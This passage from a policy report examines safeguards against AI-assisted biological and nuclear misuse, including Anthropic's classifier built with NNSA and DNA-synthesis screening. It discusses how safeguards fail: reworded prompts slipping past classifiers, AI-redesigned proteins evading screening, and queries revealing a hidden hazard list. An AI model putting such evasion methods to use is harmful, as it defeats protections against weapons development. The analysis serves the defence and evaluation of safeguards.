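The reviewers would need to work for neither the developer nor the agency that owns the list. One possibility is the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, whose aims include ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. But Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes no plan for the lab to audit classifiers, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to it, twice the government's £100 million. That funding would make it awkward for the lab to judge those companies' safeguards. Access alone would not be enough either. SecureBio points out that developers often set the scope of outside testing and that nothing requires them to act on the results.

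### GovAI's proposals for common reporting

Even a thorough audit has limited use if no one can compare it with another. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post about four developers, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published reasonable outlines of their biological classifiers. Google DeepMind did not specify in its report that it used classifiers to block harmful outputs, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining the term.

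Earlier work on common reporting standards dealt with what models can do. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological capability tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM and found that each included useful details that the others left out.

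The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, extended the idea to safeguards in June 2026 with *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by Sudarshan and Righetti. Two of the paper's seven recommendations concern comparison between companies. The first is that developers should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, with false-positive rates on benign prompts. The second is that they should report in a standard way how easily someone can get round the safeguards, and how the model performs when that happens.

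Another recommendation is that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers. Two more are that developers specify how safeguards will tighten as a model becomes more helpful for biological work, and explain how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. The last two are to give vetted researchers trusted access and to add oversight wherever a developer relaxes its restrictions.

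BioTIER's results support several of these proposals. The withheld theme shows why developers should report results by category, and the July re-runs show why one assessment per model is not enough. For a classifier trained on restricted material, publishing false-positive rates alongside detection rates would be the most valuable change. A developer could do this without revealing secret information, because the benign prompts can be public, and scientists could see whether training on the secret material had reduced how often they are mistakenly blocked.

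GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. It acknowledges that current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model and don't cover every protection around it, such as monitoring after release. Many misuse classifiers are part of that monitoring, so a developer could follow today's best testing practice and still leave its classifier largely untested.

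## A deployed example: the nuclear classifier built with the US government

The best-documented classifier that a developer has built from government threat information concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed it with NNSA and the US Energy Department's national laboratories, and announced it in August 2025. The two sides built the classifier, tested it and used it on real conversations without showing each other their most sensitive material. Anthropic also published enough figures for outsiders to check part of its account.

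### From classified testing to a shareable list

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started trying to misuse Claude. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether the models could help someone develop a weapon. They worked in a top secret computing environment, where Anthropic believed no frontier model had been placed before. There, weapons scientists could include classified details in their questions, which they could not have done with the public version of Claude.

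Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, but it told Axios it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

After about a year, NNSA drew on this testing to write its list of risk indicators. Anthropic describes the list as a way to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then turned the list into a classifier. The company did not explain how in its announcement, but Axios reports that it used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing.

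To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. It ran them all through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff judged whether the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. NNSA therefore contributed rules, expert labels and a small number of examples. Anthropic then began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic.

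### What each side kept back

NNSA withheld the classified knowledge behind the indicators. Anthropic's engineers could learn that a topic was worrying without learning why, or how it fitted into a weapon's design. Anthropic did not share its users' conversations with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that the company generated the test prompts to protect privacy. According to Anthropic, working within these limits on sharing information was harder than the technical part of the project.

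As a result, neither side could check the whole system. NNSA knew which conversations would be dangerous but not what people actually ask Claude. Anthropic had that information but couldn't always recognize the danger. For example, if a real user asked an odd technical question that scored close to the threshold, Anthropic might be unable to tell whether the detail mattered. NNSA could tell, but it would not see the conversation if the same privacy rule applied to live traffic.

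Anthropic could protect the user by inventing a question with the same technical content and asking NNSA about that instead. But the engineer writing it would have to decide which details to keep, and that may require the knowledge that NNSA is withholding.

The indicators and test prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the list of indicators is skewed towards familiar threats or out of date. Publishing the indicators would be an attention hazard.

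### What the test figures imply

In what Anthropic calls preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not state how many of the prompts were harmful, but the three figures are enough to work it out. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if *h* is the harmful share of the test set,

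1 − 0.962 = *h* × (1 − 0.948).

This gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. (Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the share could be anywhere from about 71% to 75%.)

With this mix of prompts, overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. A classifier that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate on the test. On a service where ten conversations in a million are harmful, a classifier could be 99.999% accurate by flagging nothing. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are more informative, but both are less certain than they look.

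FedScoop puts the number of test prompts at more than 300. If there were 300, about 220 were harmful, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of them. The true detection rate would probably lie between 91% and 97% if the prompts were a random sample, but Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples. A tester learns less from many variations on one example than from the same number of unrelated questions. NNSA also wrote the indicators, so the test could not show whether NNSA's ideas about risk were complete.

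The absence of false positives is weaker evidence, because only about 80 prompts were benign. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in 80 benign prompts is (1 − *f*)⁸⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.7%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 3.7%.

The next table shows what several possible rates would mean for a million conversations, ten of them harmful, if the classifier catches 94.8% of the harmful ones.

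| True false-positive rate | Chance of no errors on 80 benign prompts | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 37,000 | 0.03% |

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would have had almost an even chance of getting the same perfect score, yet it would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. So 80 prompts are too few to support Anthropic's claim that the result suggests the system would not flag legitimate discussions.

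The table overstates false flags for a general chatbot, because the benign test prompts were about nuclear subjects and most of Claude's traffic is not. A classifier is unlikely to mistake a recipe or a spreadsheet for weapons work. If one conversation in a thousand concerns nuclear subjects and the classifier never flags any of the others, the worst case in the table falls from 37,000 false flags to 37, which a small team could read. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare but not how rare, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the real one.

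A larger test would settle much of this with little effort. To show with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to run the classifier on about 3,000 benign nuclear prompts and have it flag none of them. It could write the prompts from reactor engineering courses, medical textbooks and debates about arms control, without using anything that NNSA or its users want to keep private.

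False positives and false negatives are easy to confuse. Axios first reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, and later corrected this to say that it had labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. If the first version had been right, the classifier would have wrongly flagged 52,000 of every million benign nuclear conversations.

### What live traffic showed

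Anthropic reports that the classifier also performed well on real conversations, but gives no detection or false-positive rate for them. It ran the classifier as an experimental addition to its other safeguards and did not disclose what percentage of traffic the classifier monitored. Because the classifier can only catch harmful conversations it checks, monitoring a random 20% of conversations would catch only about 19% of the harmful ones, even if it detected 94.8% of the harmful conversations it checked, as it did in testing.

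Partial coverage is less of a weakness against someone who keeps trying. Under the same invented assumptions, a user who held 20 separate harmful conversations would have about a 98% chance of triggering at least one flag if the classifier's misses were independent. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a user who finds wording the classifier misses can reuse it.

The classifier's false alarms came during events in the Middle East that drew attention to nuclear weapons, when it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then used what it calls hierarchical summarisation to review many of the flagged conversations together. This made it clear that they were about current events, and they were correctly classed as harmless.

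Anthropic concludes that synthetic prompts miss the grey areas in real conversations, and that safety tools work better in combination. Both points seem right, but the episode also reflects badly on the test. NNSA had designed the indicators to allow discussions of nuclear policy, which are close to discussions of nuclear news. Both sides had therefore already thought about the category where the mistake occurred, and writing test prompts for it required no security clearance. Summarising many similar conversations together could also have hidden any real attempt to get help among the news discussions from the same weeks. Anthropic does not say whether it tested for this.

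The evidence that the classifier catches real problems comes from Anthropic's own red team. Some of its members were using deliberately worrying prompts in routine tests of the company's systems, unaware that the classifier was running, and it flagged their prompts. This is better evidence than an announced test would give, because the testers could not adapt their prompts to suit the classifier or to beat it. For the same reason, it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against someone who knew about it and was trying to avoid it. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the classifier caught or missed, and doesn't mention catching a real attempt by an outsider.

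### Doubts about how much it matters

A nuclear weapon requires material that is extremely hard to get, so a chatbot's answers may make little difference to most people who want one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), written after workshops with nuclear security specialists, calls access to high-quality nuclear material the principal bottleneck, ahead of hazardous knowledge. It suggests that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do. The difficulty of getting material would mean a low *p* in the break-even rule, where *p* is the chance that a missed attempt leads to harm.

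The argument is weaker for states, because some already have reactors or enrichment plants and may lack design knowledge instead. But a state can employ its own physicists and run an open-weight model on its own computers, so a classifier on Claude would probably not delay it for long.

A classifier trained to recognise weapons development could also easily miss attempts to plan the theft of nuclear material or the sabotage of nuclear facilities, which the specialists at the workshops named as the most severe outcomes. An attacker planning either would want to know about a site's layout and security, and questions about those look much like questions about any other critical infrastructure.

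That ranking is not much evidence of how dangerous weapons knowledge is, however, because the workshops left out weapons development. The Frontier Model Forum explains that assessing it would have required highly classified information, so the participants concentrated on the security of materials and sites. NNSA's indicators do cover weapons development, so a developer worried about nuclear risks in general would need both the indicators and the workshops' findings.

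It is more troubling that nobody outside the partnership knows what problem the classifier solved. NNSA's testers could compare Claude's answers with classified knowledge, so they were unusually well placed to find out whether it could work out secrets for itself. Their findings are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude had produced something alarming or NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier as a precaution. Anthropic could reasonably reply that publishing the findings would show attackers where the model is most useful, but NNSA could probably say whether the testing had found a serious problem without describing it.

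Secrecy also makes it hard for other companies to do similar work. The Frontier Model Forum reports that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to understand how harm could occur, design tests for dangerous capabilities and decide how much risk is too much. The indicators helped one developer overcome this problem, but the developer had to take NNSA's judgement largely on trust.

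### Whether others have adopted it

Anthropic offered its approach as a blueprint for other developers and said it would share it through the Frontier Model Forum. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced using the indicators, although one might use them quietly to avoid revealing what its monitors look for. Five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum cited the classifier as an example of a possible safeguard, but still listed shared threat models and more information sharing as future work.

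The engineering may well be easy to copy. It would be harder to get NNSA to share the list with a second developer and then spend time checking that developer's labels.

In late 2024, Axios noted that safety testing arrangements of this kind might not survive the change of administration. The original partnership did survive, and it produced the classifier, but it has since run into political trouble over an unrelated dispute. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026, the administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem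 that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

The order concerned what agencies use, and Anthropic runs the classifier, so the order did not by itself switch it off. The order is more likely to affect the classifier's upkeep, because NNSA staff would have to use Claude to test a new version. Some cooperation between Anthropic and the government continued. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official describes a joint exercise in which Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used the Mythos model to look for weaknesses in secure government systems. It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude for nuclear risks or has revised its indicators.

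Revising the indicators is probably important, because they grew out of tests on models that are now several generations old, and people use AI differently now. Someone who once had to ask a series of revealing questions may now be able to give an AI agent a file and a general instruction, which leaves a classifier less to recognise.

NNSA seems aware that it has to move faster. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, the agency's head, Brandon Williams, says that procurement cycles of five to seven years are now too slow. The agency has worked with Amazon Web Services to authorise its first cloud environment for processing secret and restricted data. A standing environment like this could speed up testing of each new commercial model, but NNSA has described it as support for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's scientific AI programme,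 and not as a place to test safeguards.

### How far the example carries over to biology

Anthropic presents the partnership as a model for other areas of national security. The procedure would transfer to biology fairly easily. Officials could write indicators, a developer could generate prompts from them, and the officials could check the labels. But the nuclear project had advantages that a biological one would lack.

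The nuclear project had a single authoritative source in NNSA, whose staff know about nuclear weapons from maintaining a working stockpile. The US government has had no comparable experience with biological weapons since it gave up its offensive programme in 1969. Its knowledge comes from old records, defensive research and intelligence about other countries. That knowledge is spread across defence, health, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and much of the relevant expertise is outside government, in universities and groups such as SecureBio.

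A developer would therefore have to deal with several holders of threat information, each with its own rules, and decide what to do when they disagreed about a borderline question. But the classifier would be less likely to miss a threat because one holder had overlooked it, and a dispute like Anthropic's with the administration would not cut the developer off from private specialists.

Nuclear secrecy is also much more complete than secrecy in biology. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it until the government declassifies it, whereas biologists publish their results unless there is a particular reason not to. A nuclear list can show the limits of a subject that governments have largely kept unpublished. Since a biological list would mostly identify dangerous results in journals that anyone can read, specialists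 without a clearance could write much of it. Official secrets would therefore probably improve a biological classifier less than a nuclear one.

Blocking a dangerous answer may still be worth more in biology. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the nuclear field has physical barriers and mature security arrangements that biosecurity lacks, and that harmful knowledge is easier to identify on its own in biology and chemistry. In the break-even rule, *g* is probably smaller for biology and *p* larger, and these differences could cancel out. Suppose secret indicators raised the detection rate by 20 percentage points for nuclear weapons and by two for biological weapons, but a missed biological attempt was ten times as likely to lead to an attack. If the attacks were equally harmful, the secrets would prevent the same amount of harm per attempt in both fields. The amount of biology already in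 print is therefore not enough to show that the case for using secret biological material is weak.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in biology than in the nuclear field because many more people have legitimate reasons to ask about it. Students, doctors, vaccine researchers and drug companies routinely do so. If a hypothetical service handled a million conversations a day, with 1,000 about nuclear subjects and 50,000 about biology, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 10 false flags a day on nuclear subjects and 500 on biology.

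Summarising flagged conversations in groups would probably also help less in biology. When someone reads a burst of chats about a war together, the explanation is obvious. But researchers ask about hazardous organisms every week, and their questions may look no more innocent together than individually, so a reviewer might need to know who the users are.

A biological classifier would need a much larger set of benign test prompts than the 80 or so used for the nuclear classifier. Preferably, working biologists would write them and include the data files and practical questions that existing filters wrongly flag.

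Government testers also took part in OpenAI's work with UK AISI on biological safeguards, but they reported weaknesses in the filters and did not need to supply threat information. The Frontier Model Forum wants the nuclear field to learn from biosecurity, where it says specialists and AI developers have already found effective ways to work together.

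## Practice in biology: using hazard data without showing it

Companies that make DNA to order were checking requests against lists of hazards long before anyone built a misuse classifier for a chatbot. A laboratory sends a company a DNA sequence, and the company makes the molecule and ships it, so the company has to avoid making part of a dangerous virus for a stranger. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2026) cites an estimate that members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA.

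Companies usually screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids in a way that resembles a classifier's score and threshold. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), software compares each order with a curated database of sequences of concern from known pathogens, toxins and regulated agents, and sends any match above a threshold for further review. The company also checks the customer's identity, their institution and whether the stated purpose is plausible, but chatbot developers seldom know that much about a user.

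To check a DNA order against a list of hazards, someone normally has to hold both. But an order can be a trade secret, and a list that includes a little-known hazard becomes riskier with every company that holds a copy. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss nonprofit foundation, compares the two without showing either side the other's data.

### Matching an order with a hidden list

Scientists and regulators first choose which sequences to control. Software cuts each one into short, overlapping windows of fixed length. For some windows, it also adds variants that would probably still work. It then deletes every window that also occurs in harmless organisms or common laboratory tools. This step prevents most false alarms, much as harmless examples improved Anthropic's classifiers.

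SecureDNA lets the two sides compare windows privately by hashing them with a secret key. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled number that nobody can directly convert back, and equal windows give equal numbers. Because the windows are short, without the key either side could hash a huge number of possible windows and find the other's secrets by matching the numbers. A third party, the keyserver, holds the key and has to help with the hashing, which it does without seeing the windows.

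An example with small numbers shows how this works. Each calculation is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, and the number 3 represents the DNA company's window.

1. The company picks a random number, 4, and calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. It sends 12 to the keyserver.
2. The keyserver raises 12 to the power of its secret key, 5, and sends back the remainder, 18.
3. The company cancels its random number by raising 18 to the power 3, which leaves 13. (Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here, and 4 × 3 is one more than 11, so the power 3 undoes the power 4.)
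4. The company sends 13 to a database server, which looks for 13 in its table of hashed hazards.

The answer, 13, is also the remainder of 3⁵, so it matches the entry that the same window produced when the list's compilers hashed it with the same key. In symbols, if *s* is the window, *M*(*s*) its starting number, β the random number and κ the key, then

((*M*(*s*)^β)^κ)^(1/β) = *M*(*s*)^κ.

The keyserver received only 12, which could stand for any window because the company picks a new random number each time. The company never saw the key, and the database server can't turn 13 back into DNA without the key. The real system uses numbers far too large for anyone to find the key by trying every possibility.

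Anyone who stole the key could work out both the list and the orders, so SecureDNA uses Shamir secret sharing to divide the key among five keyservers, any three of which can do the hashing. The key is the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each server holds a different point on the curve. Any three of these points determine the parabola, and therefore the key, but two are consistent with every possible key. Each server applies its share separately, so the whole key never has to exist in one place. The system also replaces the shares regularly so that a thief can't combine shares stolen at different times.

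Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 real sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It recommended refusing 0.272% of them, including 0.019% that were mistakes, so about 93% of the refusals were correct. In the hypothetical chatbot service described earlier, fewer than 1% of flags were correct. But a refusal counts as correct whenever the DNA is controlled, even if the customer has a good reason to order it, as most presumably do. These customers can attach an exemption token, a digital permit signed by their institution's biosafety officer. Baum and colleagues expect about 50 legitimate requests for authorisation and about four wrong refusals a day worldwide.

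The system also detected all the controlled sequences in the test. However, the developers ran the test themselves and used sequences they had built the system to find, which weakens this evidence.

### What a yes or no still reveals

The DNA company learns whether the order matches the list. The database server learns how long the order is, whether parts of it recur in other orders, and which hashed entries it matched. A match to a public hazard reveals nothing new, and the software shows the company which hazard it found. If the entry is secret, a match confirms that someone considers the sequence dangerous, which is an attention hazard.

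How much someone can learn about the list by querying it depends on what they already suspect. There are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible 42-letter sequences, so guessing blindly is hopeless, but someone with a shortlist of 20 would need at most 20 answers. Query limits guard against blind searches. The foundation relies on monitoring to catch other suspicious behaviour, and it records each certified user's matches so that it can look for unusual patterns. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found that the list's secrecy depends heavily on these limits and monitoring, and identified an authentication weakness that a later version fixed.

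SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret is not very important, partly because most known hazards are already in public documents. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) reported in a preprint that every entry in the database was then a public hazard. They hoped to add less-known threats later, each known only to the scientist who identified it and one approved curator. SecureDNA has shown that it can check orders privately on a large scale, but there is therefore little evidence of how well it would protect a real secret. Cryptography also can't stop the people who add a secret threat to the list from disclosing it.

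A hidden list can also go out of date without outsiders noticing. NIST, the US standards agency, began monthly tests of DNA screening in August 2025, under agreements with SecureDNA and two other organisations. Monthly tests of chatbots would have revealed much sooner the changes that SecureBio found between May and July 2026.

Better lists may not be enough in the long run. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) warns that AI design tools can produce molecules whose function no longer depends on a known sequence. It proposes screening sequences by what they do, starting with toxins. Screening software would then have to judge unfamiliar cases, as a text classifier already does.

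### Releasing sensitive data in tiers

Other researchers need to read the hazardous data, which private matching doesn't allow. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists and their partners reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software missed some of them, and that updating the software made it much better at catching them. Other scientists needed the data to check and build on these results, but the same data could help someone evade screening.

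Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some wanted full openness so that scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper and gave control of the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS also provides free, open-source screening software, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026).

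IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, ranging from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the software pipelines that Microsoft considers critical. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts checks that they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to their request, including a promise not to disclose the material, before they receive it.

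The arrangement also includes long-term plans, which many secrecy agreements neglect. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storage and review indefinitely. The nuclear classifier has no comparable public plan.

Microsoft does not report how many people have applied, how many the committee refused or how long its reviews took, so outsiders can't judge whether the process is strict, fair or fast. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform of biological AI models, says a review may take up to 30 days.

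Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) also deposited with IBBIS the supplementary data for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up to the *Science* paper. IBBIS is one of the authors' institutions, so an organisation that helped produce the results has a say in who may check them. A committee with outside members would reduce this problem, as would publishing the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

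Wittmann and colleagues also identified the four screening tools they tested by number instead of by name. This avoids revealing the weakest tool to attackers, but it also withholds that information from DNA companies choosing a tool.

Tiered release is weakest after approval, because the recipient has the data and IBBIS relies on the agreement. The risk rises with every copy. If each of 40 approved researchers had a 0.5% chance of leaking the material in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. A committee can't be fully fair to applicants and also keep the material fully safe.

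### Grading pathogen data by risk

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes deciding on access to data before releasing it. It covers laboratory data used to train biological AI models and sorts it into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it. Despite the similar name, these levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Main safeguards added |
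|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is most biology | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour, a record of intent |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity | Hardware keys, hidden markers that trace a leak, alerts shared between institutions |
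| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the use | A trusted research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, a full record of where data came from |

A decoy record is false data that no legitimate project should need, so anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. Some other safeguards are less mature. At Level 3, the proposal also calls for hardware that hides data from a computer's own administrators, but it describes keeping data hidden throughout a research project as an unsolved problem that may be impossible to solve.

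In a trusted research environment, approved users run their code where the data is stored and can take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already use one, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. The machines are isolated, and the environment stores only what a project needs. With hazard data, staff could check results for dangerous sequences or instructions as well as for private details. An approved user who later becomes careless or hostile has much less to leak than one who has a copy of the data on a laptop.

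Nobody has shown that such environments can handle the training of large AI models, which requires far more computing power than most health research. The proposal would also forbid users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. It recommends measures against extracting training data. Differential privacy is one candidate, with the limits described earlier.

The rules would cover only newly created data, because scientists have already copied the existing public data around the world. The benefit would be small at first and grow as new experiments replaced older results. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives during one. That exception seems right, but officials couldn't recall the data after the outbreak ended.

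The levels also rest on the assumption that a model needs data about a trait to learn it. There is some evidence for this. When the developers of ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. But some models use only genetic sequences, with no experimental data on traits, to predict how well a virus will survive and spread. If that approach keeps improving, models will learn from Level 1 data what the proposal reserves for Levels 3 and 4, and the levels will need redrawing.

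### Objections from open science

Supporters of open science object first to the delay. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already uses committees to decide who may see human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that these committees can take months and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions. Appeals are difficult or impossible. The paper proposes a new independent board with clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. It is uncertain whether a new board could meet those deadlines.

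Another objection is that secure environments are expensive, and a large institute can afford one more easily than a small laboratory or a university in a poor country. Under the proposal, the US Congress would fund a shared platform, with user fees covering part of the cost. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, addresses the same tension between security and access for AI tools instead of data. Its two central principles are equitable access and matching controls to a tool's risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic, treats controls on data and tools as complementary answers to one problem.

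Scientists also have career reasons to release their work openly, because other people cite and build on data they can download. Restricted data has fewer readers to find mistakes, and a secret list of risk indicators has the same problem.

These objections are strongest at Level 1. A plant scientist who sequences a new crop virus would apparently have to put the data under managed access, although few people would think it useful for making a weapon. At Level 4, the delay seems reasonable because the data shows what makes a potential pandemic virus worse, few laboratories produce such data, and a mistake could kill many people. The proposal also has a benefit for supporters of open science. If developers can't easily obtain the most dangerous data, it becomes safer to release biological models openly, because outsiders can add less to them through further training.

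The hardest objection to answer is that other countries may not take part. A laboratory abroad could publish the same kind of data the next day. By the proposal's own account, it can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

### Who receives the test questions

Evaluators have to protect free-text questions, so their practice is closer to what a misuse classifier needs. SecureBio divides its tests into those it publishes, those it shares with collaborators and those it keeps to itself. It treats material as hazardous if the topic is one that models are expected to refuse under BioTIER, or after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. Using BioTIER this way is consistent, but if BioTIER omits a danger, SecureBio may also fail to protect questions about it, unless the people it consults notice the omission.

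SecureBio runs its private tests itself and doesn't give the developer the solutions or the scoring rules. A dangerous question is much more useful to an attacker with its answer than without it. SecureBio may also change or decline an assessment if it considers the protection against misuse inadequate. Its terms build on a standard that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations.

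Evaluators keep some questions from everyone because a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it. A classifier might learn to block 200 known prompts and still miss the same requests in different words. Comparing results on shared and hidden questions can reveal this, but only if the gap is large or there are many questions. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 shared questions and 60 of 100 hidden ones. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons. If it catches 75 of the hidden ones instead, chance would produce such a gap about 40% of the time. The evaluator should also divide the questions at random before sharing any, because otherwise the hidden set may be harder.

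To test a chatbot that runs on a company's computers, an evaluator has to send its hidden questions there, and the company could keep them. SecureBio's published rules don't cover how long a company may store the prompts in its logs. Alternatively, the company can bring its model to the evaluator, as Anthropic did when it placed Claude in the government's top secret environment. But most evaluators lack the computers to run a frontier model, and few companies would give one to a small nonprofit.

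### What could work for free text

The four arrangements protect different things, and only one of them can check a live request almost instantly.

| Arrangement | Who sees the raw data | What it reveals by design | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | The people who compile the list | Whether an order matches, and its length | About $5,000–8,000 a year for computing; answers faster than most web pages load |
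| IBBIS tiered release | Approved researchers | Everything in the tier they receive | An endowment; a committee reviews each request |
| Data levels with trusted research environments | Operators; approved users run code on the data | Results that pass a check | Expensive secure computing; reviews with guaranteed deadlines, if governments adopt the plan |
| Restricted benchmarks | The evaluator and, for some tests, vetted outsiders | Scores, and prompts sent to the company's computers | Specialists' time to write questions; testing is quick afterwards |

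SecureDNA's speed depends on exact matching, which fails on ordinary language. Changing a single letter produces a different hash, so the list would need an entry for every version of a request. A 12-word request with three possible wordings for each word has 3¹², or 531,441, versions, not counting changes in word order or language. A request may also be spread over a long conversation.

Similarity matching would cope better with rewording, but it is hard to do in secret. Baum and colleagues judged even the similarity searches used in ordinary DNA screening too inefficient to encrypt at scale. A language model does far more computation per request than such a search does.

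Private matching could still help a chatbot developer screen attached data files. The open guard models that LatchBio tested performed poorly on hazards hidden in such files. A developer could extract any sequences from a file and check them through a service like SecureDNA, without learning the hazard list or showing the service the user's sequences. The classifier should treat the result as one input among several, because vaccine researchers also work with controlled sequences, and a chatbot would need something like exemption tokens to recognise those researchers.

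For the rest of the text, people have to use the hazard data before the classifier is deployed. A restricted benchmark is the easiest option to adopt because its questions are already free text and evaluators already run such tests. But it only measures a classifier and gives the developer little to train on. Tiered release provides the most training data but protects it least, because the developer's staff would hold the hazardous data itself. The agreement would also have to allow them to train a commercial product on it.

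A trusted research environment seems the best place to turn hazard data into training material. A few approved specialists could read the data there and write rules for the developer, much as NNSA did with its nuclear risk indicators. The classifier itself would be better trained elsewhere, because one trained inside the environment on the most hazardous data could not leave under the rule against taking away weights, and sending every user's conversation in would be slow and intrusive. A reviewer can read a 2,000-word list of rules before it leaves and strike out any line that gives too much away, but nobody can yet do the same with a trained model's weights.

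## Laws, agreements and proposals on who may see the material

Specialists who write rules from secret hazard data must give those rules to engineers, but US law limits which engineers may read them. Four kinds of restriction matter, and a single list of risk indicators can fall under two or three at once.

### Classified, controlled and export-restricted information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out the ordinary classification system. An official marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. A reader must have a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that their work requires that information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains a chatbot's payment system therefore may not read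 a biological threat report.

The order also lets officials classify a list of public facts if the list reveals a connection that the separate facts don't. What Bostrom calls an attention hazard can therefore be classified. For example, a list of ten published papers can be Secret if it shows that those papers worry the government, even though the papers themselves stay public.

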